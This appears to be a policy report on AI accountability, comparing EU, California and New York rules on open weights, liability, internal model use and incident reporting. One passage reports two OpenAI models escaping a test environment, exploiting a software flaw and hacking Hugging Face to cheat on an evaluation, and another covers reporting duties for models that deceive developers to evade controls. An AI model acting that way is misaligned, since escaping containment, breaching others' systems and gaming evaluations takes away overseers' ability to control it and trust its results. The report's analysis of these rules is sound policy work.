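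The same freedom lets people remove safety measures, and the developer cannot recall the weights once they are released. This is a strong argument for careful testing before release, however many developers there are.

Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. Suppose DeepSeek publishes a model, a second company fine-tunes it, a volunteer compresses the result and a fourth party offers it in a medical app. If the app gives dangerous advice, any of the four could have caused it. Under the EU's one-third rule, those who made small changes do not take on the duties of a general-purpose model's developer. DeepSeek would keep its duties for the original model, although it might not know the app exists. The app's provider would have duties under other parts of the EU AI Act.

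In the EU, companies that build on other developers' models can complain to the European Commission if they believe a developer has broken its obligations, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A complaint may help a company that has received too little information about a model, but it cannot help much if the problem arose when an anonymous user modified the weights.

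New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else caused the harm. That seems fair when a stranger has removed a model's safeguards, but it could leave an injured person able to sue only a volunteer without money. When a closed model runs only on its developer's computers, fewer parties stand between the developer and the injured person, which is one of the clearest advantages of closed development for liability.

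### Models that only the developer uses

A company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. During that time outsiders cannot test it and rules that apply on release have no effect, even though the model can already cause harm. In July 2026, for example, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

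Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the incident from a company blog post, according to Yicai. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, but developers' duties had applied for almost a year.

The three sets of rules cover internal use differently. The EU treats an internal model as on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps researchers build its successor may fall outside this definition. The American federal framework, as Conner describes it, gives the government access shortly before release, which is too late to address risks that arise during development.

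California and New York require large developers to send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot read these summaries because both states exempt them from public records laws.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. California requires a report if harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also requires a report if someone dies or is injured because a developer loses control of a model or its weights. Neither Stan nor Soares reports any such harm in the Hugging Face case.

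A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the Hugging Face incident met these conditions or that it didn't. The law leaves the initial judgement to the company, which has an obvious interest in the outcome.

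California will publish anonymous statistics on incidents each year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Because there are so few large developers, describing an incident in useful detail may reveal whose model was involved. Officials may therefore publish less than they would in an industry with hundreds of companies.

### Who can demand answers

Safety oversight concerns whether a model might do serious harm. Public accountability is broader and includes whether people can find out why a developer made a decision and challenge it. The means available for both depend heavily on the type of developer.

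| Developer | Who can demand answers | Main means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | regulators, prosecutors, legislators, investors | formal requests, fines, hearings, financial disclosures | much of the information stays confidential |
| University | funders, governing boards, other researchers | grant conditions, peer review, public records laws at state universities | few of these means were designed for AI models |
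| State institute or programme | ministers, legislators, auditors | budgets, inquiries, freedom of information laws | depends on the political system |
| Open initiative | members, donors, hosting platforms | open discussion, withdrawal of work, money or hosting | nobody may remain responsible after the project ends |

Companies face the most formal scrutiny. According to Latvia's central bank, anyone can complain to the AI Office about an AI system the office supervises directly, which is mainly one built by the same company as the underlying model. A user could therefore complain to the office about ChatGPT, but would usually have to take a complaint about an app built on another company's model to a national authority. Yicai reported that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for such matters by March 2026. Complainants must give their names.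 Only the separate whistleblower channel, which is open to people who work with AI developers, allows anonymous reports, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

In the United States, the public has to rely more on officials. New York's law does not let individuals sue a developer for violating it, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general. After the November 2026 elections, the law firm WilmerHale's note to clients, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), predicted more congressional oversight and advised companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. It also advised them to check that their voluntary commitments matched what they were telling Congress and regulators. Such commitments could become more binding in practice than they look.

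Other laws can also bring out information that AI rules do not. Anthropic had to disclose its large computing commitments when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Reddit sued the company in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments. The AI Accountability Lab found no list of scraped websites in Anthropic's training data summary. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but it is slow and requires a claimant who can afford to sue.

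A university answers mostly to its funders and to other academics. Peer reviewers can ask how a team collected its data or tested its model, but they cannot order the team to withdraw the weights. Publishing code and data, as the Apertus team did, lets critics check the work without asking permission. Publication does not give them a say in how a public supercomputer is used, which is partly a political decision.

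State programmes are open to political challenge, at least in democracies. In South Korea, for example, Motif could publicly dispute its elimination from the national competition, and journalists could examine the scoring rules. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute belongs to a government, but voters cannot remove that government, so public ownership alone is a poor guide to public accountability.

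Volunteer projects often discuss their decisions more openly than any company, yet they have the weakest formal duties. EleutherAI and Ai2 are registered non-profits with staff and boards, so an outsider at least knows whom to approach, but BigScience disbanded after finishing BLOOM. Someone who finds that BLOOM generates false statements about them can inspect its weights, code and some of its data, but may not find anyone with a duty to correct it. OpenAI is clearly responsible for ChatGPT, but users cannot inspect the model to see where a false statement came from.
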